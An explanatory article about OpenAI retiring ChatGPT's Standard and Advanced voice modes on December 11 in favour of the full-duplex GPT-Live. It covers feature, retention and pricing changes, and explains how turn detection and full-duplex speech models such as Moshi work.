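# OpenAI's retirement of ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced voice modes in favor of GPT-Live

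## The announcement and the three voice modes

ChatGPT Voice lets people speak to ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, and hear it answer aloud. OpenAI has built it three times since 2023, each time on a different design, and for now all three versions are available in the app's settings as Standard, Advanced and Live. OpenAI announced in an entry dated November 10, 2026, in its *Release notes* (2026) that it will retire Standard and Advanced on December 11.

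Both older modes will keep working until that date, after which Live is to be the only option in the menu. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Voice* says that ChatGPT will automatically switch anyone who still has an older mode selected. 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on OpenAI's help pages, describes the month between the two dates as a transition period. "Retire" slightly overstates the change to Advanced, which will still run live video and screen sharing until the newer system can do both, as McNeal (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*.

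EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports two of OpenAI's reasons for running one voice product instead of three. A single option should make voice simpler to use, and the team can concentrate on improving GPT-Live, the family of models behind Live. By OpenAI's own figures, voice use has nearly doubled since July, and virtually everyone who talks to ChatGPT already does so through GPT-Live.

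OpenAI criticised the older modes in July, when it launched GPT-Live and described the earlier designs as slow or rigid. In announcing their retirement, it does not claim that they have stopped working or are unsafe. EconoTimes reports that future work will focus on deeper answers, better continuity between conversations, and more personalization. OpenAI says it is still working on these, so they are probably the areas where it thinks Live is weak.

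TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes the users angry about the decision as a small but vocal group. They can cite a precedent, since OpenAI cancelled an earlier plan to retire Standard in September 2025.

### What each mode is like to use

In Standard, the original voice mode, ChatGPT waits until the user stops speaking, turns the speech into text, writes an answer and reads it aloud. Sunny K S explains in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?* that the pauses are long and that the model misses some of the cues in how the user spoke because it works from a transcript.

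Advanced uses one model that takes in and produces sound. Answers come back sooner and can reflect things like how quickly the person is talking. But the model still has to wait for the person to stop. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's July launch post, conceded that Advanced could mistake a brief pause or a background noise for the end of the user's remark and interrupt at an unnatural moment.

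Live can listen while it talks. In an example from Sunny K S, someone asks for weekend plans and, as ChatGPT starts suggesting places, adds that the group needs somewhere indoors. Live takes in the new detail mid-reply. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is speaking or stay quiet while the user thinks. OpenAI warns in its help article that long pauses, background noise or another person's voice can still make Live talk too early, and that the mode suits one-on-one conversation better than groups.

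### Turns, delays and background models

A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before the other takes over. Standard and Advanced are both turn-based, meaning they can begin a reply only after a turn detector, which is a small model or a rule, decides that the user has finished. OpenAI uses the term "turn-based" only for Advanced and calls Standard "cascaded", after its chain of separate models. According to OpenAI, turn detection in Advanced relies on silence, so a pause for thought can cause errors.

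Full-duplex is a telecommunications term for a line that carries speech in both directions at once. *One model talks, another one thinks*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares it to a telephone call rather than a walkie-talkie, on which people have to take turns. GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it keeps processing the user's speech while it speaks. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

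TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* mentions that Advanced already let users interrupt the assistant. But a turn-based model cannot respond during the user's turn, whether with a murmur of agreement or a live translation.

Latency is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply. A few seconds hardly matter in a typed chat, but in speech they feel like hesitation. Standard has the most latency because three models have to run one after another before the user hears anything. Advanced reduced the delay by using one model for everything, but it was still turn-based. In July, OpenAI criticized Advanced more for its rigid back-and-forth than for its speed.

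The last term is what OpenAI calls delegation. OpenAI designed GPT-Live to keep a conversation going. When a request needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a second model, called the background model, and keeps talking until the result comes back. At launch the background model was GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest text model, and OpenAI said it would keep replacing it with newer ones. The quality of an answer in Live therefore depends on two models, which OpenAI can upgrade separately.

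Live is the option in the settings menu, and GPT-Live is the family of models that runs it. A mode is different from a voice, which is the sound of the speaker. ChatGPT has nine long-standing voices, with names such as Cove, Juniper and Vale, and OpenAI remastered all nine for GPT-Live. Older articles refer to "Standard Voice Mode" and "Advanced Voice Mode", or AVM. In 2025 OpenAI rebranded Advanced as "ChatGPT Voice", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*, and that name now covers the whole feature. Dictation is a separate tool that turns a recording into text the user can edit before sending.

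### From the 2023 launch to the retirement notice

OpenAI first let people talk to ChatGPT in September 2023, through the system now called Standard. According to Sunny K S, the feature went to Plus and Enterprise subscribers on iPhones and Android phones, and OpenAI suggested using it to ask for a bedtime story or settle a dinner table debate.

Advanced followed in the summer of 2024, at first for a limited group of users. It ran on GPT-4o, which could take in and generate audio directly. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* describes Advanced as an impressive step up from assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but says its limitations became more noticeable over time, above all its need to wait for the user to stop speaking.

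OpenAI's next cut, after the one it abandoned in 2025, was to remove Voice from the ChatGPT app for macOS on January 15, 2026. Voice remained available on the website and in the phone and Windows apps. 9to5Mac's *You’ll soon lose access to ChatGPT’s Voice feature on macOS* (2025) reproduced OpenAI's notice, which gave the reason as a focus on "more unified and improved voice experiences across our apps". OpenAI made a similar argument in November for dropping two of its three modes.

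9to5Mac thought the removal was probably temporary, and voice returned to the Mac about six months later, now running on GPT-Live. The July 23 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) covers the desktop app on both macOS and Windows. Besides holding a conversation, users could start tasks by voice and check on the progress of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out longer office or coding tasks.

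OpenAI released GPT-Live worldwide on July 8, 2026, on the web, iOS and Android. McNeal calls it a rival to Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant. It came in two sizes: GPT-Live-1 for Go, Plus and Pro subscribers, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. It became the default immediately, so most people who still use Standard or Advanced have chosen to. OpenAI kept both older modes available at the time and pointed users to them for video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live could not yet handle. OpenAI said it was working to add these features "soon", but five months later GPT-Live still lacks both, and OpenAI has given no date for them.

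日本時事新聞 reports that on September 9 OpenAI revised the time limits on Live and let users pick the background model and its depth of reasoning with the same controls they use in a typed chat. These controls replaced a separate voice setting with the levels Instant, Medium and High. On the same day, Go subscribers moved to the smaller GPT-Live model.

A day later OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 in its API, which lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* presents phone calls as one use, such as restaurant reservations and customer support. The November notice covers only the options inside ChatGPT Voice, so it does not apply to these developers.

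On September 23, Live gained plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other apps and services, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Voice also became available on the web and on phones in ChatGPT Work, which produces documents, presentations and spreadsheets or operates a browser for the user. A task that is still running when the user ends the call can continue in text.

On October 15, OpenAI began replacing the two July models with GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. Standard and Advanced users will move to these new models on December 11. OpenAI said the update brought more natural accents across languages and a wider range of short phrases to tell the user that a search is under way. It also added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, and a new English voice called Bubbie. Plus and Pro subscribers now get GPT-Live-1.1, and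 people on the Free and Go plans get Quip. OpenAI announced the retirement 26 days after this update.

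## What changes for users on December 11

On December 11, the Standard and Advanced options disappear from Settings > Voice, and ChatGPT automatically moves anyone who has chosen them to Live. People who already use Live will notice little beyond the shorter menu. The change applies to every plan, free or paid, as KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT Voice Modes Retire 11 December* points out.

ChatGPT adds a transcript of each voice conversation to the user's chat history, and old conversations remain there after December 11. Users can reopen these chats and continue by typing or speaking. 日本時事新聞 reports that if they speak, GPT-Live answers, even if the chat began in an older mode. OpenAI warns that the transcripts are not verbatim.

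Live's list of voices still includes the names Cove and Vale, but the remastered versions may sound different, which is one of the complaints about the change. KBY Technologies advises people to listen to their usual voice in Live before December 11, while they can still compare it with the old one.

ChatGPT will keep Read Aloud, which speaks written answers, according to 日本時事新聞. It will also keep Dictation, which OpenAI expanded on November 18. Words now appear on the screen as the user speaks, and recordings are no longer limited to ten minutes. Together the two tools come close to what Standard does, but the user has to send each message and start each reading by hand, which makes them a poor substitute for anyone who used Standard while cooking or walking.

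### The exception for video and screen sharing

With live video, a user can point a phone's camera at something and talk to ChatGPT about it. Screen sharing lets the user do the same with whatever is on the phone's screen. Both features are limited to eligible subscribers using the iOS and Android apps. They work only in Advanced, so OpenAI is keeping that mode running for them for now.

To use live video or screen sharing, a subscriber now selects Advanced in the settings and starts a voice conversation. The camera button then turns on live video, and Share Screen is in the "more options" menu. On December 11, subscribers will no longer be able to select Advanced. EconoTimes noted the day after the announcement that OpenAI had not said how people would open the two features once Advanced was gone. Two weeks later, KBY Technologies found the wording still unclear.

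The November 30 version of OpenAI's help article did not resolve this. It still told readers to use Advanced for video and screen sharing, but a few lines later it said that Advanced would retire on December 11. The camera and screen-sharing buttons may stay in the app and start Advanced when tapped. That would fit OpenAI's statement that Advanced will continue to power these features, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Anyone who depends on these features may want to try them again on December 11.

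Live accepts still images, so a user can attach a photo or screenshot during a conversation, ask about it aloud and hear the answer in the same chat. This is enough for a label or an error message, but it works less well for a repair in progress or a series of app screens, because the user has to send a new picture each time something changes. Live cannot look up or add files from the user's ChatGPT Library, although on some accounts the user can attach a file to the chat manually.

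### What users gain and lose

The table compares the three modes before the switch. "Not stated" means OpenAI's help article covers the feature for Live but does not make clear whether the older mode has it.

| Feature | Standard | Advanced | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video and screen sharing | No | Yes, for eligible subscribers on iOS and Android | No |
| Plugins | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if the account has access to them |
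| Typed text and images in the same chat | Text yes; images not stated | Text yes; images not stated | Both |
| Captions | Not stated | Yes, with the "cc" button on iOS and Android | Replies appear as text while ChatGPT speaks |
| Voices | The nine long-standing voices | The nine long-standing voices | The same nine, plus 15 more |
| Preset personalities | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Playback speed | Not stated | Not stated | No exact control; the user can ask for faster or slower speech |
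| How long OpenAI keeps audio | Until transcription ends, unless the user shares audio for training | 30 days | 30 days |

Plugins are probably the most useful addition, because they let users work with other apps, such as a calendar, by voice. When a plugin action needs approval, however, OpenAI requires the user to review it on the screen and tap to approve or decline it, rather than answer aloud.

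ChatGPT's preset personalities, which are ready-made response styles a user can choose, have no effect in Live. A user can still ask for a drier tone or slower speech, but the request applies only to that conversation, so the user may have to repeat it in every call.

The 15 extra voices include the October additions and two voices for Brazil, Viola and Rio. The selection varies by region and account. Changing the voice partway through a conversation starts a new call in the same chat.

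### What happens to recordings

The switch also changes how long OpenAI keeps Standard users' audio. In Standard, OpenAI deletes audio right after transcription, even if the transcription fails, unless the user has chosen to share it to help train OpenAI's models. In Live, OpenAI stores audio clips with the transcript for 30 days. Retention won't change for Advanced users, because OpenAI already keeps their audio, and any video they share, for 30 days.

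Deleting a chat also deletes its clips, though OpenAI may take up to 30 days to do so and may keep them longer for security, safety or legal reasons. Archiving a chat removes it from the sidebar but keeps the clips.

OpenAI does not train its models on stored clips unless the user agrees to share them. Users of personal accounts do this by turning on "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls and then a second setting for audio or video. The first setting alone can allow OpenAI to train on the transcripts. OpenAI's staff may review shared clips. If a user later stops sharing, OpenAI stops using new clips but may continue to use older ones that it has already separated from the account.

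### Time limits and prices

People moving to Live will also come under its time limits. OpenAI lists the following allowances for voice conversations in ordinary chats:

| Plan | Live allowance in any 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Free | Limited; OpenAI gives no figure and says the limits may change |
| Go | 3 hours |
| Plus | 3 hours |
| Pro, $100 a month | 15 hours |
| Pro, $200 a month | Unlimited, subject to guardrails against abuse |
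| Business Standard | 3 hours, then 1.25 credits per minute |
| Business Premium | 15 hours, then 1.25 credits per minute |
| K-12 Teachers | 3 hours |
| Older Enterprise and Edu plans | 3 hours |
| Enterprise, Edu and Clinicians plans that pay in credits | No set allowance; 1.25 credits per minute |
| Enterprise plans that pay for usage in US dollars | No set allowance; $0.05 per minute |

The allowance applies to a rolling 24-hour window, so it does not reset at midnight. A Plus subscriber who talks from 9 a.m. until noon on Monday has used all three hours. That time becomes available again gradually from 9 a.m. on Tuesday, as Monday's minutes drop out of the window.

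Until September 9, Plus and Pro subscribers who reached their limit could keep talking with the smaller GPT-Live model. Now a Plus subscriber who runs out of time has to continue in text. A call can also end earlier if it reaches the maximum session length or the conversation grows too long for the model to process. Voice in ChatGPT Work uses the same allowance, and the tasks themselves also count toward the user's Work limits. The desktop app has its own voice limits and prices.

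At the Enterprise rate of $0.05 per minute, the three hours of talk that a Plus subscriber can have each day would cost a company $9 (180 × $0.05). This price does not show what GPT-Live costs OpenAI to run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* explain that searches and harder questions count separately, under the normal limits and prices of the model that handles them. Outside developers pay the same $0.05 per minute for GPT-Live-1 in the API, and OpenAI specifies that this covers only the voice layer.

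In September, OpenAI cut the price of voice from 5 credits per minute to 1.25 for Enterprise and Edu workspaces that pay in credits.

### Custom GPTs and workspaces with later dates

OpenAI also plans to retire custom GPTs on December 11, and some press accounts don't clearly distinguish the two changes. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose, with its own instructions and reference files, and can share with other people. OpenAI announced in September, two months before the voice notice, that it would replace custom GPTs with plugins. The two retirements have separate terms, and each applies whether or not a person uses the other feature.

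There is confusion about voice conversations inside custom GPTs. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that custom GPTs will lose Advanced voice mode on December 11, but later for some corporate customers, including those that work under FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services.

For most people the loss of Advanced inside a custom GPT makes no practical difference, because the GPT itself closes on the same day. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives December 11 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs. It also confirms different treatment for two groups: FedRAMP workspaces, and workspaces for which OpenAI has approved a deferral. (A workspace is an organization's shared ChatGPT account.)

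These exceptions closely match the one InternetUA describes for voice, so the delay probably applies only to custom GPTs, which would keep Advanced for as long as they stay available, and not to ordinary voice chats. OpenAI's general voice article, which also covers Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, gives December 11 as the date for both older modes and lists no later date for anyone. An employee in a FedRAMP workspace will probably see the normal voice menu change that day too.

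The length of the delay is less certain. In September, OpenAI gave February 11, 2027, as the retirement date for custom GPTs in workspaces with an approved deferral, and warned that its dates might change. 日本時事新聞 reported on November 30 that the date was February 28, 2027, for both deferred and FedRAMP workspaces. The newer date is more likely to be right, but administrators should check the notice in their own workspace, as OpenAI told schools and universities on Edu plans to do.

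Most organizations probably know whether the FedRAMP exception applies to them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the FedRAMP version is a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise with additional accredited compliance. Customers cannot convert an existing Enterprise workspace to this version, so OpenAI has to set up a new workspace and move the users.

People who talk to a custom GPT may be able to keep something similar. Its creator can convert it into a plugin, and Live can use the plugins available to an account, so the creator should be able to use the same instructions and files by voice. 日本時事新聞 explains that the conversion covers only the last published version of the GPT and drops its choice of model. Creators also have to rebuild any custom actions (their own connections to outside services).

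The new plugin is also private at first. People who used the original GPT get access only if the creator shares the plugin with them, and they cannot convert someone else's GPT. They can still read their past conversations with the original GPT.

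## How Standard and Advanced voice work

A user might ask ChatGPT, "Should I take the job in Leeds, or stay where I am?" in a reluctant tone, pausing for 0.7 seconds after "Leeds". Standard loses the tone, while Advanced can pick it up. The pause can cause problems in either mode.

### How Standard answers the question

A speech-to-text model first converts the recording into text. In 2023 this model was OpenAI's open-source Whisper, according to *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (OpenAI, 2023). A large language model, the kind that answers typed messages, then writes the reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. For the launch, OpenAI built a new text-to-speech model that could produce a humanlike voice from text and a few seconds of sample speech. OpenAI worked with professional actors to create the first five voices.

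The delays of the three models add up. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (May 2024) reported an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the text model and 5.4 seconds with the more capable GPT-4. OpenAI described the first and last models as simple, and they probably took about the same time in both cases. If so, GPT-4 took 2.6 seconds longer than GPT-3.5 and accounted for at least about half of the 5.4-second delay.

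Even with newer text models, Standard still took about five seconds to answer in July 2026, according to Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026). Agora sells networking for real-time voice, so it has an interest in the subject, but it describes its method in detail. Its engineers played recorded English speech to an iPhone 13 through an artificial mouth, 30 times for each test condition, and timed the gap between the end of the question and the start of the reply. They used one phone in one place, so other users may get somewhat different results.

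The transcript keeps the user's words but not how the user said them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that GPT-4 could not directly observe tone, multiple speakers, or background noise. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), adds pacing to the list. In the Leeds example, the text model receives the same sentence whether the user dreads the move or looks forward to it. A transcript may keep an "um", but it doesn't record how long the user hesitated. If the speech-to-text model writes "leads" instead of "Leeds", the text model has no recording to check it against.

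The spoken reply is limited in a similar way. The text model produces only words, so it cannot laugh, sing or convey emotion through tone of voice. The text-to-speech model can base its delivery only on the written reply, and OpenAI now calls the results slow and stilted.

Standard does preserve the text model's answer. If the model writes six paragraphs about salary, rent and family, the user hears all six, word for word. A Reddit user whom TechRadar quoted in 2025 called this "a direct line" to ChatGPT's normal response, and it is one reason some people still prefer the mode. OpenAI can also upgrade Standard fairly easily by replacing the text model in the middle and leaving the two speech models alone.

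### How Advanced answers the same question

Advanced gives the recording itself to a single model, originally GPT-4o. OpenAI trained GPT-4o "end-to-end", so one neural network takes in the spoken question and produces the spoken answer. Engineers call this a speech-to-speech model.

The model can therefore respond to the reluctance in the user's voice. It might ask what is putting the user off Leeds, and it can ask gently because it also controls how the reply sounds. MacRumors' *OpenAI Rolling Out More Natural Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT* (2024) says Advanced can detect and respond to humor and sarcasm.

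Dropping the conversions to and from text also saves time. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that GPT-4o could respond to audio in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, which it compared to human response time in conversation. The average was about one-ninth of the delay with GPT-3.5 and one-seventeenth of the delay with GPT-4. OpenAI published these figures more than two months before the first users got Advanced, and the delay in the finished app has been longer.

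The drawback of Advanced is that the same model has to work out the answer and speak it. In Standard, the speech models only convert between speech and text, and a separate text model works out what to say about the job in Leeds. In Advanced, the audio model has to compare the salary with the rent, and it has to start speaking almost at once. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives acknowledged this limitation when they connected voice to the company's best text models in July.

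*One model talks, another one thinks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Advanced answered 45.3% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. It scored 0.7% on BrowseComp, which requires a model to find obscure facts on the web. Advanced can search the web, so the second score probably reflects trouble with long, multi-step searches. Few people ask a voice assistant to do anything that difficult, so the GPQA score is likely the better guide to how Advanced handles a hard question in conversation.

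Advanced also tends to say less than Standard. TechRadar found that it sometimes skips phrases, condenses clauses or adjusts its tone to the context. The spoken answer is the only one Advanced produces, because it has no separate text model to write a longer one. To some users, though, it sounded like a summary of a longer answer hidden from them.

### The turn detector

Uberti and Malkani describe turn detectors as tiny models with the difficult task of guessing when a user has finished speaking. Guessing too soon cuts the user off, and guessing too late makes the reply feel sluggish. Advanced works directly with sound, but it still needs a turn detector because it receives each turn as a separate block of audio.

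OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes a detector that treats sound above a certain loudness as speech. After a set period of silence, the detector ends the user's turn and the model can begin its reply. The guide covers OpenAI's API, and the settings inside ChatGPT may differ. Its example sets the period to 500 milliseconds, which is also the default in OpenAI's Java library. The library's reference page, *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection*, says that a shorter period brings faster replies but may make the model jump in during short pauses.

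The table shows the Leeds question under two thresholds. The numbers are invented for illustration, with an assumed delay of 0.4 seconds between the end of the turn and the start of the model's speech.

| | Threshold of 0.5 seconds | Threshold of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses for 0.7 seconds after "Leeds" | The detector ends the turn during the pause | The detector keeps waiting |
| What the model receives | "Should I take the job in Leeds" | The whole question |
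| Delay after a finished question | 0.9 seconds (0.5 + 0.4) | 1.4 seconds (1 + 0.4) |

With the shorter threshold, the model starts answering 0.9 seconds after the word "Leeds". By then the user has been speaking again for 0.2 seconds, so the two talk over each other, and the model answers without having heard the full question. The longer threshold avoids this but adds half a second to every reply, even when the user doesn't pause mid-question, which adds up to ten seconds of silence over 20 turns. The longer threshold also fails if the user pauses for 1.2 seconds.

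No fixed threshold can solve this problem, because a pause for thought can last longer than the silence at the end of a turn. OpenAI also offers developers semantic detection, in which a model estimates from the user's words how likely it is that the user has finished. OpenAI's *Client Secrets* explains that the detector waits longer if the speech trails off with "uhhm". Developers can also set the detector's eagerness. The low setting gives people time to think, and the high setting ends the turn as soon as possible.

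Semantic detection can still add delay, and it might not help with the Leeds question. "Should I take the job in Leeds" is already a complete sentence, so a detector that relies on the words could treat the user's turn as finished. Advanced's detector relies on silence, and GPT-Live has no separate detector.

The wait for silence probably explains part of the difference between OpenAI's average of 320 milliseconds and the delay that users of Advanced experience. Agora measured a typical delay of about 1.3 seconds for Advanced, and about one reply in ten took longer than 2.3 seconds. Those timings cover the full delay, including turn detection, the network and playback on the phone. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what the 320 milliseconds include, but the figure probably describes how fast the model responds once it has the audio. If ChatGPT waits for half a second of silence, as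 in the example for developers, that wait alone would be longer than 320 milliseconds.

While ChatGPT is speaking, neither mode is good at telling an interruption from other noise. When Agora played background speech during 30 replies in each mode, Standard stopped talking every time and Advanced stopped 20 times. Agora's engineers also noticed that these modes could take a murmured "mhmm" from the user as a new turn and change the subject, but they didn't measure how often this happened.

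### Which models have powered each mode

Standard began with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and later used newer text models. In July 2026, when OpenAI demonstrated the mode for comparison with GPT-Live, Standard used GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default text model since May. OpenAI has since brought newer models to typed chats, including GPT-5.6 Luna for free users in August and GPT-6 in October. Its release notes for those changes don't mention Standard, so it is unclear whether the mode now uses the newer models.

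Advanced changed much less. OpenAI launched it on GPT-4o and later added a version that ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini. In late 2025, subscribers' voice sessions began on GPT-4o and switched to the mini model once they had used up their GPT-4o minutes, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's voice mode just got a major upgrade*. GPT-5.1 was already available in text chats at the time.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's text chats in February 2026, but this did not affect Advanced voice. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that voice used a similar base model to GPT-4o but was "ultimately a different model."

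OpenAI kept updating Advanced voice. In September 2025, the company improved the speed and quality of the GPT-4o mini version. A January 2026 update for paying users made Advanced better at following instructions and fixed a bug that could make it repeat the user's custom instructions. In February, the version for free users got better at following instructions and using tools such as web search. OpenAI did not announce a move to a GPT-5 model in any of these updates.

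As a result, by July 2026 Standard users could get answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, while its successor, Advanced, still relied on an older model from the GPT-4o generation, as far as OpenAI has disclosed.

### Depth against speed

The choice between the two modes depends on whether the answer or the conversation matters more. For a question about a contract or a medical result, Standard may be worth the five-second wait for the text model's full reply. Advanced makes more sense for practicing a language, where long silences are tiresome and the user may want help with an accent or tone of voice.

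It is unclear how much better Standard's answers are, because OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with Advanced in the test results it published in July, leaving no Standard score to compare with the 45.3% on GPQA. Standard's advantage also depends on the text model behind it, and would have been much smaller, if it existed at all, with GPT-3.5 in 2023.

OpenAI could have made Advanced think for longer, but it would have responded more slowly. GPT-Realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model that OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, shows how much slower. Developers can choose how much the model reasons before it speaks. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it takes 1.12 seconds to produce its first sound at the lowest setting and 2.33 seconds at the high setting. The extra reasoning roughly doubles the wait, which users of a turn-based system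 spend in silence.

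## How GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time

Standard and Advanced run once for each complete user turn. A full-duplex model such as GPT-Live processes sound in pieces a fraction of a second long, whether or not anyone is speaking. *D2* (2026), a paper on converting turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones, treats this as the main difference between the two.

### What happens from moment to moment

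GPT-Live receives sound from the microphone continuously and sends its speech back over the same connection. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, listen or do something else, based on the newest sound and the conversation so far.

Silence is also input for GPT-Live. OpenAI's developer guide *Managing GPT-Live sessions* advises developers who want GPT-Live to speak first to keep sending audio, even if the caller hasn't made a sound yet. With OpenAI's older voice models, an app could mark the end of a user's turn and request a reply. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers to remove those commands because GPT-Live decides when to speak.

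A single model processes the incoming and outgoing audio together, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026). The model can therefore relate the user's words to what it was saying at the time. If the user says "not that one" while GPT-Live is reading out a list of restaurants, the timing helps the model work out which restaurant the user means.

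Suppose the user with the job offer asks GPT-Live the same question, again pausing for 0.7 seconds after "Leeds", and then adds a detail during the answer. The times and words in this table are invented.

| Time | User | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | Asks, "Should I take the job in Leeds" | Listens |
| 2 to 2.7 seconds | Pauses | Stays quiet and keeps listening |
| 2.7 to 4 seconds | Finishes with "or stay where I am?" | Listens |
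| 4.5 to 8 seconds | Listens | Compares the two salaries |
| 8 to 9.5 seconds | Adds that the Leeds job is only a one-year contract | Takes in the new detail and breaks off its sentence |
| From 10 seconds | Listens | Explains that a short contract makes the move riskier |

GPT-Live has no silence timer that can end the user's turn during the pause. It might still misjudge the pause and start talking, but it would hear "or stay where I am?" while speaking and could stop.

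GPT-Live should change what it is saying in response to the detail about the contract, but a murmured "right" at the same point would usually mean it should continue. The two may sound much the same for the first tenth of a second, so the model can keep talking until the next few words make the difference clear. A system that waits for a complete turn has to either treat the sound as an interruption or ignore it.

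### How an open model handles two streams of sound

OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's internals. In July, *One model talks, another one thinks* listed its size, architecture and latency among the undisclosed details. Researchers have documented other full-duplex models, which show how a model can listen and speak at the same time, although GPT-Live may do it differently.

An early example is Moshi, a model from the Paris research lab Kyutai (Défossez, Mazaré et al., 2024). It divides sound into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 frames per second, and represents each frame as eight tokens. These tokens are numbers that stand for sounds, just as a text model's tokens stand for pieces of words. The first token mostly captures what someone is saying, and the other seven capture how it sounds.

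Moshi keeps the user's speech and its own speech in two parallel streams. A third stream holds the text of Moshi's own words. Every 80 milliseconds, it repeats these steps:

1. It receives the eight tokens for the user's latest frame.
2. A large neural network combines them with the earlier contents of all three streams.
3. The model predicts a text token for itself. This is a piece of a word, or padding if no new word is due.
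4. A smaller network generates eight audio tokens, which a decoder turns into Moshi's next 80 milliseconds of sound.

Moshi produces sound all the time, but it is normally close to silent while the user is speaking. It starts talking when its next audio frame contains speech, so it needs no explicit turns. It can also talk over the user, as people do to each other. Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of speaking time.

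*ReFrame* (2026), a paper on reducing the computing cost of full-duplex models, gives the general form of this process. In simplified notation, each step is:

*y*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the user's newest frame, *y*ₜ₋₁ is the model's previous output, and *s*ₜ is its stored state from the earlier conversation. The result, *y*ₜ, is the model's next frame. Unless engineers find a shortcut, the model has to do this calculation for every frame. At Moshi's rate of 12.5 frames per second, a minute of silence takes 750 steps, the same as a minute of speech.

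The length of a frame also limits how fast the model can respond. Moshi needs 80 milliseconds to collect a frame, and it generates the finer details of its voice one frame late, which adds another 80. Its theoretical minimum delay is therefore 160 milliseconds, and Kyutai reported 200 in practice. People in conversation take about 230 milliseconds on average to respond, according to a study of ten languages that Défossez and colleagues cite.

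Moshi needed recordings of people talking over each other to learn the timing of real conversation, so Kyutai used 2,000 hours of phone calls with each speaker on a separate channel. Moshi's earlier two-stream training data came from ordinary recordings that software had split by speaker, and it contained no overlapping speech.

### Why pauses are still difficult

A model that listens continuously may still interrupt. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Moshi heard speech with pauses and started talking in about 98% of the cases where it should have stayed quiet.

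Roy and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia built PersonaPlex by training Moshi further. The released version spoke too early in 36% of tests with synthetic speech and 43% of tests with recorded conversations. Its training data included 1,217 hours of real phone calls as well as artificial dialogues. PersonaPlex kept Moshi's basic architecture, so its improvement over Moshi came from training.

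In the same tests, Google's Gemini Live spoke too early less often, in 26% and 31% of cases. But it took 1.3 seconds to reply after the user finished, compared with 0.17 seconds for the released PersonaPlex. A full-duplex model has the same tradeoff as a turn detector between replying quickly and waiting long enough, although it can use much more information to decide when to speak.

*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a later open model from Nvidia that also works in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step, its language model produces a start marker, a piece of a word, a stop marker or padding, which keeps it silent. A separate speech model turns the text into sound. Padding is the correct output at most steps, so a model could score well in training by almost never speaking. To prevent this, Nvidia gave start markers 12.5 times as much weight as padding in the main conversational training.

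In one benchmark, VoiceChat resumed its answer after 93% of the user's short acknowledgments, such as "mhmm". Nvidia still added a form of turn detection as a backup for when the model misjudges a turn. The backup uses a live transcript and simple rules about speech and silence to force the model to start or stop.

GPT-Live probably belongs to the same broad family. OpenAI's engineers write about delivering individual audio frames, and according to its developer guide, the conversation the model keeps in memory includes audio tokens. OpenAI has not disclosed how long GPT-Live's frames are, but 80 milliseconds would fit its description of decisions "many times per second".

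### Keeping the sound on schedule

A turn-based system can tolerate some variation in when a recording arrives, but in a continuous conversation a late audio frame can cause an audible gap, as Uberti and Malkani explain in their account of GPT-Live's engineering.

OpenAI therefore gave audio a fast path between the user's device and the voice model. Tool use, the background model's work and saving the conversation all happen separately. A slow web search can't delay the audio, though its result arrives late. OpenAI can also change the tools and policies around the voice model without changing the audio path.

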